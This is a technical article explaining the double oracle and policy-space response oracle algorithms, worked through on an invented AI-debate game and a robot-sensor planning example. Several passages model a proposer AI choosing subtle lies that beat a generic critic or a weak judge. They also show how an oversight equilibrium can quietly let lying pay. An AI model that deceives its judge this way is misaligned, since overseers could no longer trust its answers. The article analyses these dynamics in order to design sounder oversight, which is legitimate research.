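# Double oracle and policy-space response oracles: solving games with huge strategy spaces, and what this offers oversight training

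## Best responses, equilibria and oversight games

Double oracle is an algorithm for solving two-player games that have too many strategies to list. It keeps a short list of strategies for each player and solves the game restricted to those lists. It then finds each player's best reply to that solution among all the strategies of the original game, adds the replies to the lists and repeats. The algorithm came from planning research in 2003. *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) generalised it as policy-space response oracles (PSRO), which replaces the exact search for a best reply with machine learning, so the strategies on the lists are trained models. Programs built on these ideas have played Barrage Stratego, a board game with hidden pieces, and the video game StarCraft at a high level.

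AI safety researchers work with similar games. As AI systems take on tasks whose results people cannot easily check, one proposal is to have two systems argue over an answer in front of a judge and to reward whichever one the judge prefers. The case for this proposal rests on the claim that honest answers win at the game's equilibrium. Assessing that claim, or any procedure for finding the equilibrium, requires a few terms from game theory.

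### Zero-sum games

In matching pennies, two players called Even and Odd each turn a coin to heads or tails in secret and then reveal it. Even wins a point from Odd if the coins match and loses a point to Odd if they differ. Whatever one player gains the other loses, which makes this a two-player *zero-sum game*. A *payoff table* records the whole game, with a row for each of Even's strategies, a column for each of Odd's, and Even's payoff in each cell:

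| | Odd: heads | Odd: tails |
|---|---|---|
| **Even: heads** | +1 | −1 |
| **Even: tails** | −1 | +1 |

A *strategy* is a complete plan for playing the game. Here it is a single choice, while in chess it would have to include a move for every position that could come up. A *mixed strategy* is a probability distribution over strategies, and its payoff is the average over the draws. Suppose Odd shows heads 70% of the time. Even then earns an average of 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 points a round by always showing heads and loses 0.4 by always showing tails. Heads is therefore Even's *best response*, the strategy that earns the most against a fixed opponent or a fixed mix of opponents. Mixing can't earn Even more, because a mixed strategy's payoff is an average of the payoffs of the strategies in it, and the best of those does at least as well. A search for a best response therefore only needs to consider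 unmixed strategies.

A *Nash equilibrium* is a pair of mixed strategies from which neither player gains by changing alone. *Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis* (Wellman, Tuyls and Greenwald, 2024) gives an equivalent definition, in which each player's strategy is a best response to the other's. Matching pennies has exactly one equilibrium, in which both players show heads half the time. The *support* of a mixed strategy is the set of strategies it gives positive probability, so at this equilibrium each player's support contains both heads and tails. At any equilibrium, the strategies in a player's support must all earn the same against the opponent's mix, or the player would do better by dropping the worse ones. In matching pennies, heads and tails both earn zero.

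That zero is the *value* of the game. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that in any finite two-player zero-sum game, the highest average payoff one player can guarantee equals the lowest average payoff the other can hold them to. Every Nash equilibrium of such a game therefore gives a player the same payoff, which lets *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) replace an exchange of arguments with one number in its analysis. In games that are not zero-sum, equilibria can have different payoffs. Wellman and colleagues give the example of two people who want to attend a concert together but disagree about the composer: one equilibrium gives them payoffs of 3 and 2, and another gives them 2 and 3.

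*Exploitability* measures how far a pair of strategies is from equilibrium. It is the sum of what each player could gain by switching to a best response. If Even mixes half and half while Odd shows heads 70% of the time, Even could gain 0.4 and Odd nothing, so the exploitability is 0.4. Wang, Aristi Reina and Papadaki (2026), in *Virtual Double Oracle*, write it as

max over s of u₁(s, π₂) + max over s of u₂(s, π₁),

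where π₁ and π₂ are the players' mixed strategies, u₁ and u₂ their payoffs, and s ranges over every strategy the player has in the full game. The payoffs that the players currently receive drop out of the formula because they sum to zero. Exploitability is zero exactly when the pair is a Nash equilibrium. Papers also call it NashConv, and according to Bighashdel, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Policy Space Response Oracles*, game theorists more commonly take the larger of the two gains instead of their sum. A pair from which neither player can gain more than ε is an ε-Nash equilibrium.

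In a table this small, a best response is visible at a glance, and linear programming finds the equilibrium of a larger table in time polynomial in its size. When the strategies are neural networks, researchers look for best responses with *reinforcement learning* (RL), which adjusts a model towards behaviour that earned reward. They freeze the opponents and fix the probability of meeting each one. In every episode, the training program draws an opponent, runs a game between it and the learner, and records the payoff. It then updates the learner to make its choices in high-payoff games more probable and its choices in low-payoff games less so. Against an Odd who shows heads 70% of the time, the learner would end up showing heads nearly always. Lanctot and colleagues point out that freezing the opponents turns the game into an ordinary single-agent decision problem, to which any RL algorithm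 applies. When both players learn at once, each has to respond to an opponent that keeps changing. Even with frozen opponents, the result is only an approximate best response, because the learner may never try the strategy with the highest payoff.

### Oversight as a game

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) addresses the problem that a person may be unable to tell whether an answer is right because its flaw is too subtle to spot unaided. It proposes adding a second system with an incentive to point out the flaw. Two agents receive a question, each states an answer, they take turns making short statements, and a human judge picks the winner. In the paper's example, the question is where to go on holiday. One agent proposes Alaska and the other Bali. The judge leans towards Bali, which sounds warmer, until the first agent objects that the judge's passport will not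 arrive in time. The second agent answers that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge follows only the line of argument that the agents thought strongest, and does not have to weigh everything about both places.

Much of the later work uses an asymmetrical version in which a *proposer* answers, a *critic* objects, and the verdict of a *judge*, who may be a human or a weaker model, sets both rewards. In the experiments in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), the judge is a smaller language model that votes eight times on the proposer's solution to a mathematics question. Six favourable votes give the proposer 0.75 and the critic 0.25. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) describes a theoretical game with the same structure, in which the proposer's payoff is the probability that the judge accepts and the critic's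 is one minus that probability. These rewards sum to one, but subtracting a half from each makes the game zero-sum without changing any comparison between strategies, so the equilibria are the same. Some formats depart from zero-sum play. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tests one in which the critic may agree with the proposer, and both can win or both can lose.

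Researchers want such a game to have an *honest equilibrium*, in which the proposer gives true answers. Irving and colleagues hope that both agents tell the truth in all Nash equilibria if lying is harder than refuting a lie, which they treat as an empirical question whose answer could vary by setting. Under the later, more exact definition in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), a protocol succeeds if every equilibrium leads the proposer to answer almost all questions correctly. This allows a few wrong answers but rules out a second, dishonest equilibrium. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) also requires that debaters with realistic computing power can reach the equilibrium during training.

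Some problems allow a stronger property. A strategy is *dominant* if it does at least as well as any alternative whatever the opponent does. In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) designed a protocol that makes honesty dominant for both debaters, provided that the question splits into sub-claims and some errors among them don't change the answer. Suppose a claim holds if most published papers support it. A proposer who says that two thirds of the papers do, when in truth most do not, must be lying about at least a sixth of all the papers. A critic who checks one of the papers cited as support at random therefore has at least a one in four chance of exposing a lie. If the proposer says 50 out of 99, a single false entry could flip the conclusion, and random checks would rarely find it. The critic may then object that the argument is too fragile, and the proposer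 loses.

This theory describes the game, but training might never reach the play it describes. In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) object that a winning honest strategy can exist without the learner being able to find it. They also allow the judge to make mistakes. In their model, on some problems a learner with a perfect judge makes only d mistakes, but if the judge gives k wrong verdicts, the learner is forced to make a number of mistakes proportional to d times k.

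### A debate game with five strategies

A small invented game shows how an honest equilibrium works and what it depends on. The proposer answers questions from a fixed set and has three strategies: answer honestly (H), tell a crude lie (L1) or tell a subtle lie (L2). The critic can make a generic check (G) for common kinds of error or a targeted check (S) of the exact step where a subtle lie fails. Each cell gives the proposer's win rate before the judge, and the critic wins the rest.

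| | G (generic check) | S (targeted check) |
|---|---|---|
| **H (honest)** | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| **L1 (crude lie)** | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| **L2 (subtle lie)** | 0.9 | 0.1 |

The proposer can guarantee 0.6 by playing H. To see that no strategy guarantees more, let the critic use S with probability q and G otherwise. Against this mix H earns 0.6, L1 earns 0.2 and L2 earns

0.9(1 − q) + 0.1q = 0.9 − 0.8q,

which is at most 0.6 whenever q is at least 3/8. A critic who uses S that often holds every proposer strategy to 0.6 or less, so the value of the game is 0.6.

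Honesty is the proposer's only equilibrium strategy. In a zero-sum game, an equilibrium strategy must guarantee at least the game's value, here 0.6, against every reply. Against S, honesty wins 0.6, but L1 wins only 0.2 and L2 only 0.1, so putting any probability on either lie drops the proposer below 0.6. For instance, a proposer who told the subtle lie one time in ten would win 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.55.

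Every q from 3/8 to 1 is an equilibrium strategy for the critic. Against an honest proposer both checks earn the critic 0.4, so its reward gives it no reason to keep q at or above 3/8. If q drifts down to 1/4, the subtle lie earns 0.7 and the proposer would gain 0.1 by switching to it. If the critic gives up S altogether, the gain is 0.3. The critic could not gain by switching in either case, so 0.1 and 0.3 are also the exploitabilities of the two strategy pairs. Someone watching only the proposer would see honest answers throughout and could not tell whether lying had become profitable. An honest equilibrium is therefore weaker in practice than the dominance that Li and colleagues prove for their protocol. In this game, H beats L1 whatever the critic does, but it beats L2 only if the critic keeps up the targeted check.

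The threshold also depends on the judge, because the judge's verdicts determine the values in the table. If the judge often failed to follow the targeted check and L2 won 0.5 against S instead of 0.1, the critic would need to play S three quarters of the time. If L2 won more than 0.6 against S, it would beat H in both columns and the equilibrium would be dishonest. Elasky and colleagues give some reason to take that possibility seriously. They paired stronger debating models with weaker judges on coding and logic tasks, and adding a critic made the judge's labels more accurate in three of the five pairings. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge tended to report the critic's objection without checking it. They acknowledge that five pairings is a small sample.

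### Why nobody can write down the full table

The debate game's payoff table has only six cells because its strategies are made up. Zhang and Sandholm (2024), in *Exponential Lower Bounds on the Double Oracle Algorithm in Zero-Sum Games*, describe a version of matching pennies in which one player picks a string of k bits and the other tries to guess it. The number of states needed to describe the game grows only in proportion to k, but each player has 2^k strategies. At k = 20, that is about a million strategies each and a payoff table with about 1.1 trillion cells.

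The number of strategies grows even faster when players can react to what they see, because a strategy must specify a response to every possible observation. A critic who reads a ten-bit message and replies yes or no must plan for 1,024 possible messages and therefore has 2^1024 strategies, a number with 309 digits. Zhang and Sandholm note that turning a game of this kind into a table can make it doubly exponentially larger.

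Games played in text have even larger strategy spaces. In *Playing Large Games with Oracles and AI Debate*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2023) describe a language game with 2^n possible responses of length n, where n is in the hundreds or thousands. At n = 300 there are already more than 10^90 responses. A critic in a real debate has even more strategies than that, because each strategy has to assign an objection to every answer the proposer might give.

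Solving such a game from a short list of strategies is possible only if some equilibrium puts all its probability on a few strategies. The string-guessing game has no such equilibrium, because its one equilibrium spreads each player's probability evenly over all 2^k strings. Wang and colleagues cite evidence that many benchmark games have small sets of strategies that matter. The debate game has an equilibrium with one strategy for each player, H and S, although confirming this requires knowing what L1 and L2 would earn against S.

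## Running double oracle with exact best responses

Checking an equilibrium such as H and S means finding each player's best response, and in many large games a specialised search can do this without writing out the table. Double oracle solves a game by running such searches repeatedly. McMahan, Gordon and Blum devised it in *Planning in the Presence of Cost Functions Controlled by an Adversary* (2003) for a robot that has to cross a building while an opponent decides where to put sensors. An *oracle* is any procedure that takes the opponent's mixed strategy and returns a response. Their oracles are *exact*, meaning they always return a best response among all strategies in the full game.

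### The procedure

In the 2003 paper, the first player minimises a cost. The steps below are for the debate game, where the first player is a proposer who wants a high win rate and the second is a critic who wants to lower it.

1. Pick a start set for each player. One arbitrary strategy each is enough. These sets are the players' first *populations*.
2. Solve the *restricted game*, in which each player may use only its population. The solution is a mix p for the proposer and a mix q for the critic.
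3. Give q to the proposer's oracle, which returns the best response among all proposer strategies. Record its win rate against q as the upper bound, and add it to the population.
4. Give p to the critic's oracle and do the same. The proposer's win rate against the critic's best response is the lower bound.
5. Stop if both responses were already in the populations, or if the upper bound exceeds the lower by no more than a tolerance ε fixed in advance. Otherwise go back to step 2.

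Step 2 is a small linear program. It chooses a probability for each strategy in the proposer's population and the largest number v such that the proposer's mix wins at least v against every strategy in the critic's population. A mirror-image program gives the critic's mix.

The two numbers recorded in steps 3 and 4 bound the value of the full game. No proposer strategy wins more than the upper bound against a critic who plays q, so the value can't be higher. A proposer who plays p wins at least the lower bound against any critic strategy, so the value can't be lower. The difference between the bounds is the exploitability of the pair (p, q). Each round therefore produces a candidate solution and an exact measure of how far it is from equilibrium, using one small linear program and two searches.

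### The debate game, round by round

Suppose the proposer starts with the crude lie L1, the critic starts with the generic check G, and the oracle breaks ties in favor of responses already in the population.

| Round | Proposer's population | Critic's population | Restricted equilibrium | Best response of proposer | Best response of critic | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | L1 | G | L1 against G | L2, wins 0.9 | G, proposer wins 0.2 | 0.7 |
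| 2 | L1, L2 | G | L2 against G | L2, wins 0.9 | S, proposer wins 0.1 | 0.8 |
| 3 | L1, L2 | G, S | L1 against S | H, wins 0.6 | S, proposer wins 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 4 | H, L1, L2 | G, S | H against S | H, wins 0.6 | S, proposer wins 0.6 | 0 |

In round 3, any critic mix that plays S with probability at least 7/8 is an equilibrium mix, and in round 4 the probability need only be at least 3/8. The table shows the critic always playing S in these rounds, but exploitability is the same for every equilibrium mix.

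Exploitability rises from 0.7 to 0.8 in round 2. The proposer has found a lie that wins 90% of the time against a critic who knows only the generic check, so in the restricted game's solution the proposer always tells that lie. In the full game, however, the critic could cut the proposer's win rate from 0.9 to 0.1. Adam, Horčík and colleagues (2020) point out in *Double Oracle Algorithm for Computing Equilibria in Continuous Games* that the gap between the bounds need not shrink every round, even in finite games, so a rise does not by itself mean that something has broken.

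McMahan's 2006 doctoral thesis, *Robust Planning in Domains with Stochastic Outcomes, Adversaries, and Partial Observability*, gives pseudocode that keeps the highest lower bound and the lowest upper bound found so far and returns the strategies that produced them, which may come from different rounds. This takes little extra computation and helps anyone who may have to stop early. On the debate game, the gap between these running bounds is 0.7, 0.7, 0.4 and 0 in successive rounds. A user who stopped after round 2 would keep the proposer's mix from round 1, which guarantees 0.2, instead of the newer one, which guarantees only 0.1.

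The order in which the strategies are added matters more than the numbers. Double oracle adds the subtle lie L2 first, because L2 earns 0.9 against a critic with only the generic check, while honesty (H) earns 0.6. It then adds the targeted check S, which does better than the generic check against L2 but no better against H or L1. If the oracle had missed L2, the critic would have had nothing to gain from learning S. Honesty is added last, once S has made the subtle lie nearly worthless.

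By round 4 the populations contain every strategy in the game, so double oracle saved nothing on this table. It does better from other starting sets. Starting from H and G, exploitability is 0.3, then 0.8, then 0, and the crude lie is never added. Starting from H and S, the procedure stops in the first round, after one call to each oracle.

### Why it stops, and why the answer is right

The proof has two halves, and they depend on different assumptions. Write U(x, y) for the proposer's win rate when the proposer plays x and the critic plays y. In a given round let (p, q) be the restricted equilibrium, w = U(p, q) its win rate, x′ and y′ the two oracles' responses, and

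hi = U(x′, q), lo = U(p, y′).

*The procedure always stops in a finite game.* Suppose neither response is new in some round. Then x′ was already in the proposer's population, and because (p, q) is an equilibrium of the restricted game, nothing in that population earns more than w against q. So hi ≤ w, and for the same reason lo ≥ w. The gap hi − lo is therefore at most zero, and the procedure stops in that round. Every earlier round must therefore add at least one missing strategy, and a finite game has only finitely many to add.

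That half of the argument doesn't need an exact oracle, since an oracle that returned poor responses would also run out of new ones eventually. The argument does need an exact solution of the restricted game. If an approximate method replaces the linear program, the populations can stop growing while some gap remains. Wang and colleagues observe in their work on Virtual Double Oracle that people who run these methods on large games rarely solve the restricted game exactly.

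*The result is an equilibrium of the full game.* Suppose the procedure has stopped with hi − lo ≤ ε. Take any proposer strategy x in the full game, even one the procedure never added to the population.

- U(x, q) ≤ hi, because x′ is the best response to q. **This line needs the proposer's oracle to be exact.**
- hi ≤ lo + ε, by the stopping rule.
- lo ≤ w, because lo is the lowest win rate that any critic strategy leaves to p, and w is an average over such strategies. **This line needs the critic's oracle to be exact.**

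Together these give U(x, q) ≤ w + ε, so the proposer can't gain more than ε by changing strategy. For the critic, let y be any strategy.

- U(p, y) ≥ lo, because y′ is the best response to p. **This line needs the critic's oracle to be exact.**
- lo ≥ hi − ε, by the stopping rule.
- hi ≥ w, because hi is the highest win rate that any proposer strategy gets against q. **This line needs the proposer's oracle to be exact.**

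So the critic can't push the win rate more than ε below w, and (p, q) is an ε-Nash equilibrium of the full game. If ε = 0, it is a Nash equilibrium.

A small repair would make the third line of each list hold even with a bad oracle. If the critic's oracle returned something worse than the strategies already in its population, the user could notice that lo was above w and replace lo with w. The first line of each list can't be repaired this way, because it is a claim about every strategy in the full game, and only the oracle has searched the full game. The bounds on the value also need an exact oracle. For example, the value is at most hi because no proposer strategy beats hi against q.

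This half of the proof doesn't depend on p and q coming from a restricted game, so the same test applies to any pair of mixes. *CAP-DO* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) builds on this in an inspection game where a defender checks three of up to 40 targets and an attacker hits three, which gives each player up to 9,880 strategies. The values of the targets change from one instance to the next. A model trained on solved instances proposes the start sets for a new one, and ordinary double oracle then runs from them, with exact best responses over the full game. A poor proposal adds rounds but can't produce a wrong answer that passes the test. Under a fixed limit on rounds, this method certified more instances, with fewer oracle calls, than runs from generic start sets did.

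The same paper shows that the number of expansions is at most the number of strategies in the full game minus the number in the start sets. In the debate game this cap is 5 − 2 = 3, and the run above reached it. For a game with 2^300 strategies the cap is too large to be useful, and the number of rounds to expect in practice is a separate question. The paper also shows that if no payoff changes by more than δ, the gap of a fixed pair grows by at most 2δ. If a new judge changed no win rate in the debate game by more than 0.05, the equilibrium found in round 4 would have an exploitability of at most 0.1.

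### Stopping rules and ties

Implementations often use a weaker stopping rule than the gap. *Games Over Observation Spaces in Multi-Agent Capture the Flag* (2026), which applies double oracle to a game of attackers and defenders, reports that they more commonly stop when the value of the restricted game changes by less than some threshold between rounds. This rule is easy to compute, but it can stop the algorithm while the gap is still large.

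The debate game shows how this can happen if the oracle breaks one tie differently. In round 1 the critic faces only L1, against which G and S are equally good. Suppose the oracle returns S instead of G. L2 and S then both enter after round 1, so round 2 has L1 and L2 against G and S. The proposer's best option there is the crude lie, which wins 0.2, the same value as in round 1. Someone who stops once the value settles would report that the proposer should tell crude lies and win a fifth of the time. But the gap between the bounds is still 0.4, because honesty would win 0.6. One more round adds H and closes the gap.

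Under the gap rule, the same tie does no harm, and the run takes three rounds (0.7, 0.4, 0) instead of four. Zhang and Sandholm list three choices that the algorithm leaves open: the starting strategies, which equilibrium of the restricted game to use when there are several, and which best response to add when several tie. The proof holds for any of these choices, but the number of rounds can depend heavily on them.

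McMahan's thesis explains how a best response can be correct but nearly useless. If the opponent's current mix never leads to some part of the game, a best response can do anything there, and the strategy enters the population with arbitrary behaviour in that part. A critic trained against a proposer who tells only crude lies might respond to subtle ones at random. McMahan's remedy is to alter the opponent's mix slightly, giving a small weight to a strategy that tries everything, and compute the best response to that. In the debate game, a proposer who told the subtle lie once in a hundred times and the crude one otherwise would win 0.207 against G and 0.199 against S, a tiny difference but enough to make an exact oracle choose S.

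Adam and colleagues extended the algorithm to games with infinitely many strategies, where the counting argument above fails, and proved that for any ε above zero it still stops after finitely many rounds. In one of their test games, a version of Colonel Blotto in which two commanders divide their forces over several battlefields, the algorithm converged much faster when it started from the three plans that put everything on a single battlefield than when it started from a random plan. They explain that the optimal plans lie on a regular grid and that best responses to grid points are also grid points, whereas a run that starts from a random plan may never reach the grid.

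### One oracle, and Benders' decomposition

When one player has few enough strategies to include them all in the restricted game from the start, only the other player needs an oracle. McMahan and colleagues present this *single oracle* version first. It applies a method from Benders (1962), *Partitioning procedures for solving mixed-variables programming problems*.

Benders dealt with optimisation problems that become easy once some of the variables are fixed. As the literature review *The Benders Decomposition Algorithm* (2016) describes it, the full problem has far too many constraints to list, so the solver keeps a *master problem* with only a few of them. Solving the master problem gives values for the difficult variables. The solver then uses a *subproblem* to look for constraints that these values violate, adds any it finds to the master problem, and repeats.

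In the debate game the difficult variable is q, here the probability that the critic plays S. The critic wants the smallest v such that no proposer strategy has a win rate above v, so the win rates worked out earlier give the constraints v ≥ 0.6 for H, v ≥ 0.2 for L1 and v ≥ 0.9 − 0.8q for L2.

The master problem contains the constraints for the proposer strategies found so far. The subproblem is the proposer's oracle, because the best response to q is the strategy whose constraint q violates most. At q = 1/2, the starting point the 2003 paper suggests, honesty (H) wins 0.6 and the subtle lie (L2) wins 0.5, so the oracle returns H. With only H's constraint in the master problem, every q gives v = 0.6, so the next step depends on which q the linear program returns. If it returns q = 0, the oracle finds that L2 wins 0.9, the solver adds L2's constraint, and the next q must be at least 3/8.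 If it returns q = 1/2 again, the oracle returns H again and the procedure halts. L2 never enters the population on that path, but the answer is still right because the exact oracle compared L2 with H.

McMahan's thesis describes the method as the dual of Dantzig–Wolfe decomposition, which adds variables to a linear program instead of constraints. It is also a special case of Kelley's cutting-plane method, which approximates a curved function with straight lines and adds a line wherever the approximation is too loose. Double oracle adds both variables and constraints.

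The aim was to save memory. If the robot's opponent has two sensors to place among 100 possible locations, there are 4,950 placements, and the single oracle version has to store a separate list of costs for each one, covering every move the robot could make.

### The robot and the sensors

The 2003 experiment used a map of a hall at Carnegie Mellon University, furnished with overturned tables and boxes for games of robot laser tag. The robot starts at a fixed point and has to reach a goal. Its strategies are paths, and the opponent's are sensor placements. In the paper's illustrated example, a sensor can go in any of four places and face any of eight directions, giving 32 possible placements. The robot can't detect the sensors, so it has to choose its path without learning anything on the way. It receives a penalty of 1 for each cell it moves and a penalty for being seen, which falls linearly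 from 20 next to a sensor to 10 at the edge of the sensor's range. At the equilibrium for this example, the robot randomises over several paths, and the opponent puts 99% of its probability on four placements.

For the robot's oracle, McMahan and colleagues used Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard method for finding shortest paths. Given the opponent's mix, each cell has an expected cost, and the best response is the path with the lowest total expected cost. For the opponent's oracle, they computed the expected cost of every placement against the robot's mix and chose the placement with the highest. They compared double oracle with a single linear program for the whole problem, which also avoids listing every path. The program describes the robot's mixed strategy by how often the robot makes each move from each cell, so on a grid of 135 by 113 cells with 16 directions of movement it must solve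 for about 244,000 frequencies.

| Problem | Grid | Sensor placements | Direct linear program | Double oracle | Rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 54 × 45 | 32 | 56.8 s | 1.9 s | 15 |
| B | 54 × 45 | 328 | 104.2 s | 8.4 s | 47 |
| C | 94 × 79 | 136 | 2,835.4 s | 10.5 s | 30 |
| D | 135 × 113 | 32 | 1,266.0 s | 10.2 s | 14 |
| E | 135 × 113 | 92 | 8,713.0 s | 18.3 s | 30 |
| F | 269 × 226 | 16 | not attempted | 39.8 s | 17 |
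| G | 269 × 226 | 32 | not attempted | 41.1 s | 15 |

Double oracle was about 476 times faster on problem E, but that figure somewhat overstates its advantage. McMahan and colleagues say that the times for C, D and E were partly due to the commercial solver running short of memory on a computer with 512 megabytes. They also left the overhead of calling the solver out of double oracle's times. Problems A and B are a fairer comparison, and there double oracle was about 30 and 12 times faster, respectively. It did not sacrifice accuracy for speed. McMahan's thesis, which reports the same experiment, gives the tolerance as ε = 0.005, against a cost of 1 for a single step.

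The speed comes mainly from the structure of the problem. Once the opponent's mix is fixed, it becomes a shortest-path problem, which Dijkstra's algorithm solves far faster than a general linear programming solver can. The robot's oracle took 90% or more of the total time in most runs, and solving the restricted games took almost none.

The equilibrium also needed few strategies. Problem E finished in 30 rounds, so neither population can have contained more than 30 strategies when it was solved, out of 92 placements and an astronomical number of paths. Most paths are never a best response because they go far out of the robot's way or run in loops. Small populations also saved memory. On the largest grid, 32 lists of costs take up about 236 megabytes, nearly half of what the machine had. Double oracle beat the single oracle version on all seven problems. The margin was widest where there were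 many placements, which McMahan and colleagues attribute to double oracle needing fewer of these lists.

Double oracle was slowest relative to the linear program on Problem B, which has the same grid as Problem A but ten times as many placements. It took 47 rounds, compared with 15 on A. The termination proof only limits the number of rounds to the number of strategies in the full game, which is vastly more than 47.

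## How many rounds double oracle needs

The termination proof guarantees only that double oracle stops by the time it has added every strategy in the full game, and in some games it has to add them all. In rock-paper-scissors, suppose a win is worth 1 point and both players start with rock. Each player's best response is paper. Once both populations contain rock and paper, the restricted equilibrium is paper against paper, and the best response is scissors. Exploitability is 2 in each of these two rounds. In round 3 the populations contain all three moves, the players mix them equally, and exploitability drops to 0. Smaller populations would not have been enough, because the game's only equilibrium uses all three moves.

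An equilibrium with small support, like the one in the robot experiment, removes this obstacle, but it does not guarantee an early stop. Double oracle still has to find the few strategies in that support, and each search returns a best response to the opponent's current mix, which may not be one of them.

### Guessing a string and naming the bigger number

The string-guessing game has no small equilibrium. Zhang and Sandholm show that double oracle needs exponentially many rounds to solve it exactly, regardless of the starting strategies or how the algorithm breaks ties. The picker's oracle adds a string that the guesser doesn't have, the guesser's oracle adds the same string a round later, and this continues until both populations contain every string. With 20-bit strings, that takes about two million rounds.

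Double oracle reaches an approximate solution much sooner. When both populations contain the same t strings, the players mix them equally and the guesser wins one time in t. The picker could cut that to zero by switching to a string outside the population, and the guesser can't gain by switching, so exploitability, measured in win probability, is 1/t. It falls to 1/100 after about 200 rounds, whether the strings have 20 bits or 2,000. In general, an ε-equilibrium of this game takes a number of rounds proportional to 1/ε.

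Zhang and Sandholm's main example is harder because a loose tolerance doesn't help. In the *bigger-number game*, each player names a number from 0 to n − 1. Equal numbers score 0. Otherwise the bigger number scores 1, or 2 if it is bigger by exactly one, and the other player loses the same amount. The top number never loses and every other number loses to it, so the only equilibrium is for both players to name n − 1. Each player's support contains a single strategy. Here is the run for n = 8 when both players start with 0:

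| Round | Each population | Restricted equilibrium | Best response | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 against 0 | 1, scores 2 | 4 |
| 2 | 0 to 1 | 1 against 1 | 2, scores 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 0 to 2 | 2 against 2 | 3, scores 2 | 4 |
| 4 | 0 to 3 | 3 against 3 | 4, scores 2 | 4 |
| 5 | 0 to 4 | 4 against 4 | 5, scores 2 | 4 |
| 6 | 0 to 5 | 5 against 5 | 6, scores 2 | 4 |
| 7 | 0 to 6 | 6 against 6 | 7, scores 2 | 4 |
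| 8 | 0 to 7 | 7 against 7 | 7, scores 0 | 0 |

Naming 7 in round 1 would also have beaten 0, but it would have scored only 1. The bonus for winning narrowly makes the next number up the unique best response, so an exact oracle must return it. If the opponent plays a mix whose largest number is m, then m + 1 beats everything in the mix and collects the bonus against m, so any number above m + 1 scores less. The largest number in either population therefore rises by at most one per round.

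A lucky start would help, since a player who begins with 7 already has the answer. But if the starting numbers are random, both fall in the lower half a quarter of the time, and double oracle then needs at least n/2 rounds. Zhang and Sandholm show that n can be very large even when the game is very small. The players write their numbers in binary, one digit at a time, without seeing each other's digits. The game only has to track whether the numbers are still equal, could still end up one apart, or are already further apart, which takes a few states per digit. With 20 digits, n is about a million, and an unlucky start leads to more than 500,000 rounds.

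The exploitability column can't be used to predict this, since it is 4 in both round 2 and round 7. Keeping the best bounds found so far doesn't help, because they don't change either. Stopping when the value of the restricted game settles is worse. That value is 0 in every round, which is also the value of the full game, so the algorithm would stop in round 2 and return the strategy of naming 1, which loses 2 points to anyone who names 2.

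The debate game can produce the same climb if subtle lies come in grades. Suppose there are 100 lies of increasing subtlety in place of the subtle lie L2, and 100 checks in place of the targeted check S. Each check catches every lie up to its grade. Against that check, the lies it catches have a win rate of 0.1, and subtler lies have a win rate of 0.9. Honesty still wins 0.6 against every check. Suppose also that both oracles break ties in favour of the lowest grade, and that the run starts with honesty (H) and the generic check (G). The proposer's oracle adds the grade-1 lie, and a round later the critic's oracle adds the grade-1 check. Honesty becomes the proposer's restricted equilibrium strategy again, so the proposer's oracle adds the grade-2 lie, which wins 0.9 against the grade-1 check. Exploitability alternates between 0.3 and 0.8 for 200 rounds and reaches 0 in round 201.

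The final equilibrium is as small as the original game's, with H against the top check. In every earlier odd-numbered round, the proposer is honest in the restricted equilibrium even though there is a lie that wins 90% of the time. If the proposer's oracle had returned the subtlest lie first, the run would have taken three rounds.

### What the lower bounds assume

The graded lies are slow only because of how the oracles break ties, while the bigger-number game has no ties. Zhang and Sandholm sort their examples by how much bad luck each needs to be slow, and they also distinguish games by structure. In a *fully observable* game, both players always know the current state, although they may move at the same time. In a *tree-form* game, each position can arise in only one way, so describing the game requires listing every possible history. Other games can have much shorter descriptions because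 many histories lead to the same state.

| Game | Zero-sum | Fully observable | Tree-form | Strategies per player in the smallest equilibrium | What makes double oracle slow | Gap below which the bound applies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| String guessing | yes | yes | no | 2^k | any start, any ties | about 2^−k |
| Bigger number | yes | no | no | 1 | random start, no ties arise | a constant |
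| Bigger number without the bonus | yes | yes | no | 1 | random start, worst-case best responses | a constant |
| Incrementing game | no | no | yes | 1 | worst-case start and restricted equilibria | about 1/k |
| One matching-pennies state among k | yes | yes | yes | 2 | worst-case start, restricted equilibria and best responses | about 1/k |

In each row, k sets the size of the game, and the number of rounds grows like 2^k. The simpler the game's structure, the less favorable the assumptions needed to get this growth. For example, without the bonus for winning narrowly, every higher number is an equally good response, and the exponential bound assumes that the oracle always returns the lowest of them. An oracle that picked among them at random would jump about halfway to the top each time, and it would finish a game with a million numbers in roughly 20 rounds or fewer.

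In the last game, chance picks one of k states. One state is matching pennies, and in the others the first player does best by always playing 1. The second player's oracle keeps returning strategies that tie with ones already in its population, and if ties are broken in the worst possible way, the gap stays at 2/k for 2^(k−1) rounds. Adding a response only if it gains at least some fixed amount α prevents this slowdown. This rule doesn't help in the bigger-number games, where each new number gains as much as any strategy could. Zhang and Sandholm leave open whether the rule guarantees a reasonable number of rounds in every zero-sum tree-form game, and whether a tree-form game can be slow without worst-case choices.

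We can't tell from this how many rounds double oracle takes on a typical game. Zhang and Sandholm built their examples to be slow, and they report that in practice tens or hundreds of rounds produce strong play even in games too large to enumerate. Strong play against available opponents is weaker evidence than low exploitability, but nobody can compute exploitability exactly in games of that size. *An Exact Double-Oracle Algorithm for Zero-Sum Extensive-Form Games with Imperfect Information* (Bošanský, Kiekintveld and colleagues, 2014) describes the expected number of rounds as an open problem even for games written as a simple table. The worst case is therefore too pessimistic for planning a run, and no theorem guarantees that the round counts reported in practice will be enough.

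### Recombining moves instead of whole plans

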